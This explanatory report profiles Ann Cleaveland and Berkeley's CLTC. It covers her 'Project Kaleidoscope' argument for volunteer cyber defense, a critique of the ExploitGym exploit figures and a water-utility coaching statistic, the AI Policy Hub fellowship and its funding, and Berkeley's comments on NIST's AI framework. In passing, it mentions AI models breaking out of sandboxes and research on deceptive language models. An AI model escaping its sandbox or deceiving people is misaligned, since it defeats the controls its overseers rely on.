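# Ann Cleaveland, the UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's work on AI governance

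## Ann Cleaveland, her center and her view of what universities should do

Ann Cleaveland is the executive director of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research center in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. Lawfare's *Ann Cleaveland*, a contributor's biography, says she builds partnerships, runs daily operations and looks after strategy there. She was previously senior director of strategic planning at the ClimateWorks Foundation, where she worked with a large group of climate funders. In 2021 she helped start the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, which she now chairs. A cybersecurity clinic is a university program in which supervised students give free security help to local organizations. Her research interests used to include the governance of cyber risk, which a more recent biography, Tech Policy Press' *Ann Cleaveland*, expands to "cyber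 and AI risk".

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) began in November 2014 with a founding gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Most of its AI governance research happens in a program called the AI Security Initiative, which was about five years old when CLTC published *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*. According to that report, Jessica Newman directed the program and Anthony Barrett led the team that wrote its guidance for developers of general-purpose AI. The CITRIS Policy Lab is a separate group within CITRIS, a University of California research institute, and works on technology policy. The two groups ran a fellowship for graduate students, the AI Policy Hub, and have jointly advised state governments. Cleaveland runs the center, but the arguments in the resulting AI policy papers are those of Newman, Barrett, Brandie Nonnecke and the other colleagues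 who wrote and signed them.

Many of the papers went to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency that writes technical standards and voluntary guidance. Before NIST or another agency drafts a rule or a guide, it may publish a request for information, a notice with questions for the public to answer. A public comment is a written reply to such a notice or a written criticism of a draft the agency has released. Anyone can submit one, and the agency does not have to follow it.

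### Project Kaleidoscope

Cleaveland's fullest statement on AI is *Project Kaleidoscope*, an article that the website Tech Policy Press published on June 5, 2026. The article is about cyber defense and mentions AI policy only in passing, but it sets out a definite view of what universities are for.

She starts with a test by Berkeley researchers in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks on 157 of 898 known software flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Then she considers who will suffer. A month earlier, a ransomware attack through a flaw in Canvas, a teaching platform, had disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 schools and colleges. Banks and large software companies are racing to fix their flaws before attackers get models like these. A food bank, a volunteer fire department or a rural water utility mostly can't, because it has neither the budget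 nor the skilled staff. In her view, free software and free AI credits don't help much either, since somebody still has to install and run them, so the remedy is to send these organizations people.

Her roadmap has four parts:

1. Expand cyber volunteering through groups that already exist, such as university clinics, state civilian cyber corps and corporate volunteer programs.
2. Fund shared service hubs that give community organizations continuing security support below market price. The hubs could get early access to defensive AI models from the leading labs.
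3. Build regional networks that tie volunteers, hubs and government help into something long-term.
4. Teach the organizations enough about security to take part in protecting themselves.

The name plays on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gave selected organizations early access to Mythos. A glasswing is a butterfly, and a kaleidoscope is a swarm of butterflies.

In this plan, universities run clinics and research which kinds of help work and how to copy them. Cleaveland names Berkeley and Vanderbilt for the research. The clinics are more developed than the research. Berkeley's Citizen Clinic, a course in the School of Information, began in 2018. In June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million to bring the consortium to 20 clinics by 2025, and the consortium's goal is a clinic in every state by 2030. Cleaveland is arguing for the expansion of a network that she chairs and helped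 to found, as she discloses in her author's note. Her role makes the evidence matter more, and for the volunteer programs the article gives mostly counts of activity, such as thousands of volunteers deployed.

### The exploit figures

The figures of 157 and 120 come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Each task gives an AI agent the source code of a real program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has two hours to use these to build an attack that runs unauthorized code. As proof, it must fetch a secret string it could not otherwise reach. Another AI agent then checks that the attack used the described flaw and not an easier one.

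Cleaveland leaves out two conditions of the test. The researchers had switched off standard defenses, such as shuffling memory addresses so that an attacker has to guess where code and data are. When they re-ran the successful attacks with those defenses on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked. They had also switched off the filters that AI companies use to block misuse. With OpenAI's filters back on and the default prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. The headline numbers therefore measure what the models can do without these protections, and a criminal with an ordinary account would have got much less out of GPT-5.5.

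Other features of the test lower the numbers. Each agent got one try. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when Wang and colleagues gave it six hours. It had broken into 226 targets, counting attacks that used a flaw other than the assigned one. Some of the 898 flaws may not be exploitable at all.

Anthropic notes that all 898 flaws already have patches. This makes the test more relevant to Cleaveland, who worries about organizations that don't install patches. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyberattacks target known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, partly because fixes need testing and often downtime. The choice of software fits her case less well. ExploitGym covers the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine and a range of open-source programs, but not Windows, which the dentist's office in her article probably runs. Axios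 partly fills this gap by reporting that Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of 21 kernel bugs and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in under six hours.

Newer models have since surpassed these figures. Mythos Preview's 157 is 17.5% of the tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, again without production safeguards. OpenAI dropped the time limit for its own models, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the two-hour runs, though the company found that the limit made little difference. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published a harder test, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and in which nobody had planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model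 breached the network in all 12 runs. The institute had turned the safeguards off for this test too (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). These results strengthen Cleaveland's first premise, which was already sound in June.

### Does a coach make the difference?

The weak point in Cleaveland's argument is the step from "these organizations need help" to "human help works". She supports it with a single figure, writing that a water utility with a human coach was three times more likely to complete a cyber resilience program than a utility working alone.

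The "three times" figure comes from a pilot by the Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit that offers free security training to small organizations. Microsoft sponsored the pilot, and a Washington think tank was a partner. Each utility named a "Cyber Leader", who worked through lessons on passwords, software updates, phishing and file storage, met regularly with a coach, and then wrote an incident response plan. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished. Twelve of the 72 chose to go without a coach. The report gives completion rates of 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without.

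Those rates can't be right. If 12 utilities had no coach, then 60 had one, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, but only 43 utilities finished. The two percentages also add up to exactly 100, which completion rates for two separate groups would do only by coincidence. They do fit as shares of the 43 that finished.

| How to read 76.7% and 23.3% | Finished with a coach | Finished without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
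| As completion rates among 60 and 12 utilities | 46 | 3 | 49 |
| As shares of the 43 finishers | 33 | 10 | 43 |

On the second reading, 33 of 60 coached utilities (55%) and 10 of 12 uncoached ones (83%) finished, so the result would favor the uncoached utilities. This doesn't show that coaches do harm, since 12 utilities are far too few, and the error may be in the report's group counts rather than its percentage labels. But the report's own totals don't support the "three times" claim. Cleaveland took a published figure at face value, as did Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site that repeated the 77%. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap* raises the advantage to "over 300% higher", although even the stated rates would make it about 230%.

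Even if the arithmetic were correct, the comparison would have a selection problem, because the utilities chose whether to have a coach. Those that declined may have been more confident, or less committed, and either would affect who finished. The institute's older numbers look better for coaching. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* cites a pilot with coaches in which 72% finished, against 11% and 41% in two pilots without. But the report doesn't show that the participants in the three pilots were alike. One participant also said she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach.

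Completing the program means something when it is verified, because the utility must then submit its security policies and response plan and attest that it trained its staff. But by September 2024, when 35 utilities had finished the program, only five had gone on to get the verified certificate. Several others had stopped at 84%, apparently because a lesson headed "Congratulations" came up at that point and they thought they were done. The evidence on security itself is a survey of 57 respondents, more than 90% of whom said they understood the basics better. Nobody checked whether the utilities patched faster afterwards, or tested whether they could withstand an attack.

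The pilot supports Cleaveland better with a finding she doesn't cite. When respondents explained why they might not act on what they had learned, they most often named a lack of security staff (26 responses) and a lack of money (24). Some were their utility's only employee. This closely matches her diagnosis and suggests that advice isn't enough, even when a person delivers it. Utilities also need someone to do the work, which favors the shared service hubs in her roadmap over a student or volunteer who leaves after a few months.

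### Could software do it instead?

A skeptic could accept the shortage of people but doubt the remedy, because the AI models that find flaws for attackers also find them for software makers, who can fix a flaw once for everybody. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round of work with Anthropic's models has left Firefox with fewer and subtler bugs. If updates then install themselves, the food bank is safer without a volunteer's help. Canvas, Cleaveland's own example, runs mostly as a hosted service that its vendor maintains, so a clinic student at one of the affected schools could have helped the school recover but could not have fixed the flaw.

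This works for browsers and cloud services, but much less well for a water plant with old control equipment that staff are afraid to restart, and it does nothing about weak passwords or a missing recovery plan. Cleaveland doesn't weigh these two kinds of case against each other, though the right amount of human help depends heavily on how common each one is.

Her idea of giving the hubs early access has held up well. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers of access to its stronger security models for approved defenders. Applicants must pass identity checks and sign legal attestations, and individual accounts need hardware security keys. A volunteer fire department almost certainly won't manage that, so it would need an intermediary. Cleaveland wants the hubs to fill that role, and a regional hub with professional staff could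 meet the requirements.

### From cyber defense to AI policy

No direct statement by Cleaveland on what universities should do about AI policy was found, though one may exist in a talk or an interview. The closest source is the Directors' Letter in the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's 2023 report, which carries no names and presumably speaks for the faculty directors as well. It presents the AI Security Initiative as an early start on a problem that caught others off guard, and says that its research "has informed regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The framework is voluntary guidance, so "regulation" is too strong a word. The letter also describes part of the center's mission as helping decision-makers act with foresight.

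Her view on AI policy therefore has to be inferred from *Project Kaleidoscope* and the programs she directs. In the article, universities train people by giving them real work for someone who needs it, and they study what helps so that others can copy it. The center's AI programs look similar. Graduate students work on policy problems, and researchers turn their findings into advice for agencies and developers. Cleaveland also writes that communities can act "regardless of whether or how soon federal AI regulation arrives". That position fits the work of her center, whose AI researchers have put a lot of effort into a voluntary framework for companies.

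## Training graduate students in AI policy

The AI Policy Hub was a one-year fellowship in which graduate students at UC Berkeley each researched a question about AI policy. CITRIS (2022) announced it in March 2022 as a joint program of its Policy Lab and the AI Security Initiative, and the first fellows began that fall. Brandie Nonnecke of the Policy Lab and Jessica Newman of the AI Security Initiative co-directed it. The Hub took in three cohorts totaling 18 fellows, who worked under 11 faculty advisors, according to CITRIS's short March 2026 retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*.

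The idea resembles Cleaveland's argument for sending trained people to organizations that can't protect themselves, but here it is governments that are short of expertise.

### How a fellowship year worked

Each year began with the selection of six students. CITRIS's notices list them but don't say how many applied or who chose them, which matters later because of who funded the program. Each fellow spent the academic year researching one specialized topic and drawing policy recommendations from it. In CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, Newman said the research should look at what is happening now from technical, political, legal and ethical angles, and far enough ahead that policies are not "out of date by the time they are enacted".

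The fellows had faculty and staff mentors, attended hands-on training sessions and met policymakers, according to *2022 Grants* by the Future of Life Institute, the Hub's funder. *2022 Grants* doesn't describe what the sessions covered, but four online workshops that the CITRIS Policy Lab ran in fall 2024 give a fair idea of what such training involves. The workshops were for University of California researchers in general, and the lab doesn't mention whether the Hub's fellows attended.

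CITRIS Policy Lab's *Science Communication & Policy Impact Workshops* describes the sequence of workshops. In the first, researchers practiced explaining their work to the public. A week later, they learned to identify its policy consequences and describe them in grant applications and a short memo for officials. The third workshop covered policy briefs and presentations, and included an hour of writing help for people chosen to submit a memo to the Day One Project, a Federation of American Scientists program that develops and publishes policy proposals. The fourth covered answering agencies' requests for information and commenting on bills and proposed rules, which the center's staff do regularly.

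The year ended with a public symposium in April. The first, in 2023, was online, with keynotes by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the law professor Pamela Samuelson. The roboticist Ken Goldberg was among the keynote speakers in 2024, according to CITRIS's *Shaping Technology Policy*. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, gave the keynote in 2025. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025) reports that policymakers attended that year but doesn't name any, so it's hard to know whether the fellows were presenting to people who write rules or mostly to a friendly campus audience.

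### Who the fellows were

The Hub promised to bring disciplines together. How far it did so depends on the year.

| Cohort | Fellows | Degrees | Departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Zoe Kahn, Zhouyan Liu, Cedric Whitney | 5 doctoral, 1 master's | Not given in CITRIS's announcement |
| 2023–24 | Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu, Janiya Peters, Guru Vamsi Policharla | 6 doctoral | 5 electrical engineering and computer sciences, 1 information |
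| 2024–25 | Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze, Mengyu Han, Audrey Mitchell, Ezinne Nwankwo, Laura Pathak | 4 doctoral, 1 master's, 1 law | 3 electrical engineering and computer sciences, 1 public policy, 1 law, 1 social welfare |

CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* gives only degree levels for the first group. Eight of the other 12 fellows came from one department, electrical engineering and computer sciences. The second cohort came mostly from engineering, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*, while the third came from a mix of fields.

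The students' work is a little more varied than you would expect from their departments. Nwankwo, a computer scientist, worked on how to use data-driven tools responsibly in social services. Training an engineer to write for legislators may also be more valuable than training another policy graduate. But engineers who work mostly with each other are likely to miss the legal and administrative constraints that determine whether an agency can adopt a recommendation.

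### From a question to a paper

The 2024–25 topics show what kinds of questions the Hub treated as AI policy. Han studied how to gather reports of AI incidents so that regulators would have evidence. Mitchell examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings, and Pathak looked at how to involve the people an AI system affects in its development and use. Chaudhuri worked on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person. He wanted to let users set their own level of privacy without making the model unreliable.

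Fairoze studied cryptographic methods for verifying the provenance of AI systems. Such methods often use digital signatures. A developer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, then uses the secret key to compute a short code from a piece of the model's output. Anyone with the public key can check that the secret key's owner made the code and that no one has changed the output since.

A valid signature identifies where a text came from, but policy is difficult because readers can infer almost nothing from a missing one. The text may have been written by a person or by a model whose developer doesn't sign its output, or someone may have removed the signature. Lawmakers who require provenance marks therefore have to decide who must sign and how to treat output from models that anyone can download and alter. A cryptographer can tell them which of these problems better mathematics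 could solve.

The clearest published output from a former fellow is *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which Ritwik Gupta of the second cohort wrote with Walker and colleagues. They argue that regulators have focused too narrowly on "foundation" and "frontier" models, terms that are a poor basis for rules because nobody defines them consistently. They also argue that policy debates often ignore data, even though a fairly small model outside the usual definitions can match a large one if it has the right data.

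President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because that threshold depends only on the size of the training run, it would not cover a much smaller model trained on dangerous material. But the order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In that one area, officials had already taken the kind of step the paper favors, 11 months before the paper appeared. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

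The paper may not have come out of Gupta's fellowship. It appeared in September 2024, after his year had ended, and its title page lists the Frontier Data Initiative. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity lists the second cohort's topics without matching them to names, but one of them, computer vision for first responders, fits Gupta's research much better than a paper on model thresholds does. The other topics included preventing deception by language models, strengthening the safety mechanisms of generative models, and publicly verifiable proofs that an AI system is fair and reliable.

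### Did fellows change national policy?

In its 2026 retrospective, CITRIS wrote that the fellows had "helped to embed technical defense into national policy", but it named no fellow or policy, so the claim can't be checked as written. CITRIS referred readers to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for the research itself, so better documentation may exist.

The term "technical defense" is also unclear. It could refer to protective techniques, such as Fairoze's provenance methods or the second cohort's verifiable proofs, or to the military. An Oxford Martin School biography describes Gupta as technical director for autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and as an advisor to the FBI on AI. He was probably the best placed of the 18 to shape national policy. But the biography doesn't connect either job to his work at the Hub, and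 it lists him as a fellow at three other Berkeley centers that could claim the same credit.

To support the claim, CITRIS would need to identify a government document that cites a fellow's work, or an official who can say how they used it. Similar wording would be weaker evidence, and would count only if the fellow's recommendation came first. The recommendation in Gupta's paper did not come before the executive order's threshold for biological models, so the threshold is not evidence for the claim.

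The Hub also set out to train people, and the evidence for that would be what the 18 fellows did next. This evidence would have the same problem as the water utility pilot. A program that picks ambitious students who already want to work with government will have alumni who work with government, whether or not its mentoring had any effect. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out would help. With six places a year, the comparison would be rough but more informative than a count of cohorts.

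### Who paid for it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, recommended two grants to Berkeley for the Hub. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $450,000, and its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists another $600,000. The two are easy to mistake for one because the institute posted nearly identical web entries for both in 2023. The October 19 entry, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), is for the $600,000 grant. The July 5 entry gives no amount, but its wording matches the 2022 grant.

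Together they come to $1.05 million, or about $58,000 per fellow if all of it went to the three cohorts, though some presumably paid for staff and events.

An obvious concern is that the Future of Life Institute was campaigning on AI policy while paying for policy research. In March 2023, during the first cohort's year, the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI, which more than 33,000 people signed. That October its president, Max Tegmark, recommended to a US Senate forum that Congress set up a central federal agency and make developers of advanced general-purpose AI liable for the harm their systems cause. Of the $4.4 million the institute spent on its own activities in 2022, 15% went on staff for advocacy in the EU and the US. These staff pushed to bring general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act and urged NIST to address extreme risks and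 general-purpose systems in its AI Risk Management Framework.

Newman, Barrett and Nonnecke advise governments on these same subjects. A funder with a position on a draft rule was supporting a program at a center that also comments on the draft, and could end up hearing its own view repeated under a university's name. In 2023 the funder, the Future of Life Institute, also recommended $481,000 for a nonprofit's work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Hub partner founded by Russell, the 2023 keynote speaker.

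There is little sign that the institute steered the fellows' work. Its stated mission is to prevent extreme, large-scale risks, yet the last cohort worked on court procedure, social services, privacy settings and public participation. The second cohort's work on safety mechanisms and deception by language models is closer to the institute's concerns, but plenty of computer scientists would choose those topics without encouragement. The institute also has its own doctoral fellowships for research on existential risk from AI, and it picks those fellows itself.

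Gupta's paper even conflicts with the funder's position. The institute is proud of having helped bring general-purpose models like GPT-3 under the EU's rules, while Gupta and colleagues think that regulation centered on a class of powerful models has an unstable basis. One paper, written after the fellowship ended, can't prove that the program was independent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that students felt bound to agree with the funder.

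In its grants, the institute praises the Hub because it "strengthens interdisciplinary research approaches to AI policy while expanding inclusion of diverse perspectives". Nonnecke had said nearly the same thing in the launch announcement. The similar wording is a small clue that the institute adopted Berkeley's description of the program rather than writing a brief of its own. That description gives the institute no role in choosing fellows or topics.

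It is unclear how the fellows were selected. Presumably Newman, Nonnecke and the faculty chose them, as in most university fellowships, and confirmation from CITRIS would settle most of the question. The overlap between the institute's campaigns and the staff's own advice is harder to dismiss, because the topics are the same. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity did at least disclose the relationship by thanking the institute by name among its funders for 2023.

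### After spring 2025

The fellowship appears to have ended with the third cohort, which CITRIS announced on September 3, 2024. The news list in CITRIS's *Policy* runs to late October 2026 and includes neither a fourth cohort nor an April 2026 symposium, and the March 2026 retrospective describes the cohorts in the past tense. CITRIS hasn't given a reason. A lack of funding is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* doesn't include the Hub, though it lists only some of the institute's grants.

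CITRIS has since moved toward placing students in government. Its responsible tech fellowship, open to undergraduate and graduate students from four University of California campuses, offered internships with state departments in spring 2026. On May 21, students, mentors and state leaders met in Sacramento for a final showcase under CITRIS's partnership with the California Department of Technology, and in October CITRIS invited applications for 2026–27. Interns start with an official, whereas Hub fellows started with a research question and then had to find an official who cared about the answer. The internship approach is much closer to how Cleaveland's cybersecurity clinics work and should make it easier to find out whether anyone used the result.

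## Commenting on NIST's framework and other federal drafts

In 2021 NIST asked the public what should go into its planned AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to finding, measuring and handling the risks of AI systems. On September 15, six Berkeley researchers submitted a 27-page response. Over the next year, they and a changing set of colleagues commented on the framework three more times.

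Three of the six signatories, Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and graduate researcher Ifejesu Ogunleye, worked in CLTC's AI Security Initiative. Brandie Nonnecke signed for the CITRIS Policy Lab, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Caroline Jeanmaire for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Ann Cleaveland did not sign. She is cited only as a co-author of a 2020 CLTC report on how digital platforms should communicate risk, with her name misspelled "Cleveland".

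The submission has a short summary, five general points, and answers to ten of NIST's numbered topics. All five general points and seven of the ten answers end in a recommendation, so an official could find the recommendations without reading the rest. The other three answers mostly refer NIST to CLTC's reports. The researchers also advised NIST to keep in close touch with AI experts, and named their three centers as sources of that expertise.

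### What the researchers asked for

NIST had already said that it would consider risks to society as well as to individuals. The researchers wanted it to spell out three kinds:

- **Democracy and security:** personalized disinformation, automated surveillance of dissent, and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure.
- **Human rights and wellbeing:** discrimination, loss of privacy, false health information, and the energy use of large models.
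- **Global catastrophe:** events that kill millions of people or cost trillions of dollars, for example if AI made nuclear deterrence less stable.

Their reason was that a company assessing its own product will tend to miss such risks. A catastrophe looks very unlikely, may lie beyond the company's usual planning horizon, and would mostly harm other people. Assessing a single product also won't reveal some failures. For example, if hospitals, banks and power companies all build on the same model, a single flaw in it could affect them all at once.

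They also asked NIST to look beyond intended uses. NIST's notice was inconsistent, covering unanticipated uses and misuse in one passage but only "intended use cases or scenarios" in another. A model like GPT-3 has no single intended use, so a developer who assesses only the planned ones will overlook much of what people do with it. The researchers suggested borrowing the "misuse case" from cybersecurity, which describes how an attacker or a careless user could cause harm with a system.

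A related request was to assess how general a system is, meaning how widely people can apply or adapt it. Ideally, a narrow system would pass this check quickly and cheaply. A general one would get a deeper risk assessment, covering more uses and a longer period, which the developer would repeat over time. Failure to check a system's generality would count against its trustworthiness.

The researchers also asked for standard incident report templates so that developers could compare what went wrong, much as security teams already do when they disclose software flaws. They wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers too. They argued that as systems grow more complex, the developers may be the only people who can judge the danger, so they need a safe way to reach outside authorities when their employer won't listen. Finally, they asked NIST to encourage organizations to avoid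 a system if its risks to rights, values or safety are unacceptable.

### What ended up in the framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out 16 months later. It lists outcomes for organizations to aim for, under four headings: Govern (responsibilities and culture), Map (a system's context and risks), Measure (assessing those risks), and Manage (acting on them).

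| Request in 2021 | What NIST wrote in AI RMF 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover three kinds of society-wide risk | Mentions threats to rights, harm to society and catastrophic risk, but groups effects by whether they fall on people, organizations or ecosystems | Partly adopted |
| Look beyond intended uses | Map includes anticipating the risks of uses beyond the intended ones | Adopted |
| Assess how general a system is | Generality is not among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Absent |
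| Provide incident templates, audits and whistleblower protection | Govern calls for identifying incidents and sharing information, but has no template and no protection for whistleblowers. NIST recommends separating the people who build a model from those who verify it | Partly adopted |
| Avoid systems with unacceptable risks | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risks | Adopted |

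The last row is weaker than it looks because NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is too much. Where no law or industry rule settles the question, each organization decides for itself, and a company with a high tolerance for risk may never reach the point where it has to stop. The researchers had warned of this problem, saying it would be hard to address risks to society through a voluntary framework.

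Generality may have been missing because, unlike other characteristics such as safety and privacy, it doesn't make a system more trustworthy. It only means that the system needs closer examination. The researchers partly recognized this when they suggested that generality might instead be a factor that affects the other characteristics, but they didn't say how to measure it. CLTC later wrote its own guidance for general-purpose models, the Berkeley Profile.

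The researchers had more success with a procedural request, which asked how often and under what conditions NIST would update the framework. NIST promised a formal review by 2028, a system of version numbers, and a twice-yearly review of comments on the Playbook, the framework's online companion. It gave no criteria for deciding when an update is due.

### Following the wording from draft to draft

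The table shows agreement, but NIST could have picked up these ideas from many places. Comparing its drafts is a better test, because coincidence is much less likely when a commenter proposes a particular phrase missing from one draft and it appears in the next version.

In January 2022, the Berkeley group responded to the concept paper that NIST had published before the two drafts. It commented on the first full draft on April 28, 2022. The six signers were Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke, doctoral candidate Dan Hendrycks, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and CLTC postdoc Richmond Wong. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) told NIST that the draft did not sufficiently cover AI risks, "especially systemic and societal risks".

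They mainly asked NIST to restore a passage on catastrophic risk that it had included in the concept paper and then dropped. They had a good argument that the idea already belonged in risk management, since NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework leads, through two other documents, to a scale on which organizations can rate an expected impact as "catastrophic" for society.

NIST did not put the passage back in the section on risk-management challenges, where the researchers had suggested putting it, but the next draft did say that development should stop where "catastrophic risks are present". NIST also dropped a confusing division between "technical" and "socio-technical" characteristics, which the researchers had criticized, and renamed "Resilience or ML Security" roughly as they had proposed. It did not add the examples of risk thresholds they had requested for the framework's section on risk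 tolerance.

All of the six except Wong signed UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, dated September 28, 2022. Its main request was that developers identify misuse cases and other beneficial uses of a system, alongside the uses they had planned. It also contains the best evidence of influence on NIST. NIST had written that organizations "will want to identify and track emergent risks". The researchers thought this might not be accurate and proposed "risk management efforts will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", which is the exact wording in AI RMF 1.0.

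That change makes almost no practical difference, but another is more substantive. In April the researchers had asked NIST to expand a phrase about adversarial "use" of a model to "use (or abuse/misuse)". NIST didn't change the phrase in the second draft, but the researchers asked again in September, and the final text has "use (or abuse or misuse)". NIST also added "potentially beneficial uses" to the item on a system's intended purposes, as they had requested.

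The misuse edit took two attempts, five months apart. A research center with permanent staff can sustain that effort, which would be hard for a student on a one-year fellowship.

The September comment also shows what the researchers meant by usable guidance. They asked NIST to cite their own recent paper in the Playbook and offered several pages of text copied or adapted from it. For misuse cases, the procedure runs roughly like this:

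1. Bring in security staff as well as the product, policy and ethics teams.
2. List the ways someone could misuse the system, drawing on published catalogs of attacks.
3. For each one, note whether the attacker would be attacking the system or using it to attack something else.
4. Add the results to the organization's risk assessment.
5. Repeat at each major stage of development, and at least once a year or so.

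In the same comment, they offered a simpler alternative to measuring generality. A developer could sort a system into one of three groups: large general-purpose models, narrow applications built on such models, and small stand-alone systems. The first group has the most potential to affect society as a whole. Almost anyone could do this sorting, unlike the assessment they had proposed a year earlier.

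CLTC claimed in its 2023 report that its research informed the framework, and the matching phrases support a modest version of that claim. NIST almost certainly read the September comment closely and used some of its wording. It is much harder to tell whether the comments changed what NIST thought the framework should cover.

### Others asked for the same things

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later funded the Hub, also answered NIST's 2021 request. Its *Response to the request for Information* has a counterpart to every row in the table above. The institute wanted NIST to add generality as a characteristic of trustworthiness, plan for unknown uses, and address catastrophic risks. It also asked for incident reporting, auditing, options such as whistleblower protection, and processes for avoiding unsafe systems. Some details differed; for instance, the institute wanted NIST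 to run a confidential incident database, while the Berkeley researchers wanted templates that developers could adopt themselves.

The institute's earlier writing also has a longer match with NIST's concept paper than any of Berkeley's does. The institute had written about AI effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", and called for "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects". Both phrases appear in the concept paper, as Barrett and colleagues quote it. The idea is that a harm that is rare for each user can still affect many people when a system is widely used. If a recommendation algorithm has a billion users and radicalizes 0.1% of them, that is a million people. So when the Berkeley researchers asked NIST to restore its passage on catastrophic risk, they were probably defending the institute's wording.

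The comments were also not all independent of each other. Shortly before the April comment, Barrett offered in an online forum to talk with anyone in AI safety or governance who was preparing a comment. In September, the Berkeley researchers took part of their list of systemic risks from the Future of Life Institute, which they credited. Sharing ideas this way isn't improper and probably makes comments better, but it means that five similar comments may represent one idea that circulated among five groups, in which case nobody can tell whose comment persuaded NIST.

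CSET, a policy research organization at Georgetown University, also praised several revisions in the second draft that matched its recommendations. One was a fuller account of the framework's audience. The Berkeley researchers had asked NIST in April to distinguish the groups involved more clearly, and in September they too praised the revision.

Much of the persuasion may also have gone unrecorded. NIST held three workshops and many small meetings while writing the framework, and it credits the "AI community" as a whole. Proving that a comment made the difference would require NIST's internal drafts or its staff's recollections. The next best method is to search all the other comments for the same phrase. That search would probably not find the sentence on emergent risks, since two groups are unlikely to have come up with it separately, but it would find requests like the broad ones in the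 2021 submission.

### Federal comments since 2023

Biden's 2023 executive order also gave NIST new tasks on AI, and NIST again asked for advice. Barrett, Newman and colleagues answered for CLTC and the CITRIS Policy Lab in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*. Nonnecke also signed, along with Evan Murphy and Krystal Jackson, research fellows at the AI Security Initiative. NIST (2024) then released four drafts for comment by June 2, including a profile that adapts the AI RMF to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

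NIST received more than 80 comments on the profile. Its list includes one from "UC Berkeley", received on the day of the deadline. Barrett and Newman are the obvious candidates, given their record, but other Berkeley groups also work on AI, and the group that wrote the comment isn't named in the list. This entry is therefore not enough to credit CLTC with anything in the final profile.

It is unclear whether CLTC commented on NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models or answered the White House's 2025 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The plan, published on July 23, 2025, affects the center's earlier work either way. In it, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, which NIST is now revising.

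Some of what the Berkeley researchers asked for in 2021 falls under the White House's list of material to remove. They had listed disinformation among the main risks to democracy and wanted diverse teams to look for risks. The framework's Govern function has a category on workforce diversity, which is an obvious candidate for deletion. The list doesn't include the wording on misuse and catastrophic risk. Even a clear success with NIST can be temporary, because a later administration can order the text removed.

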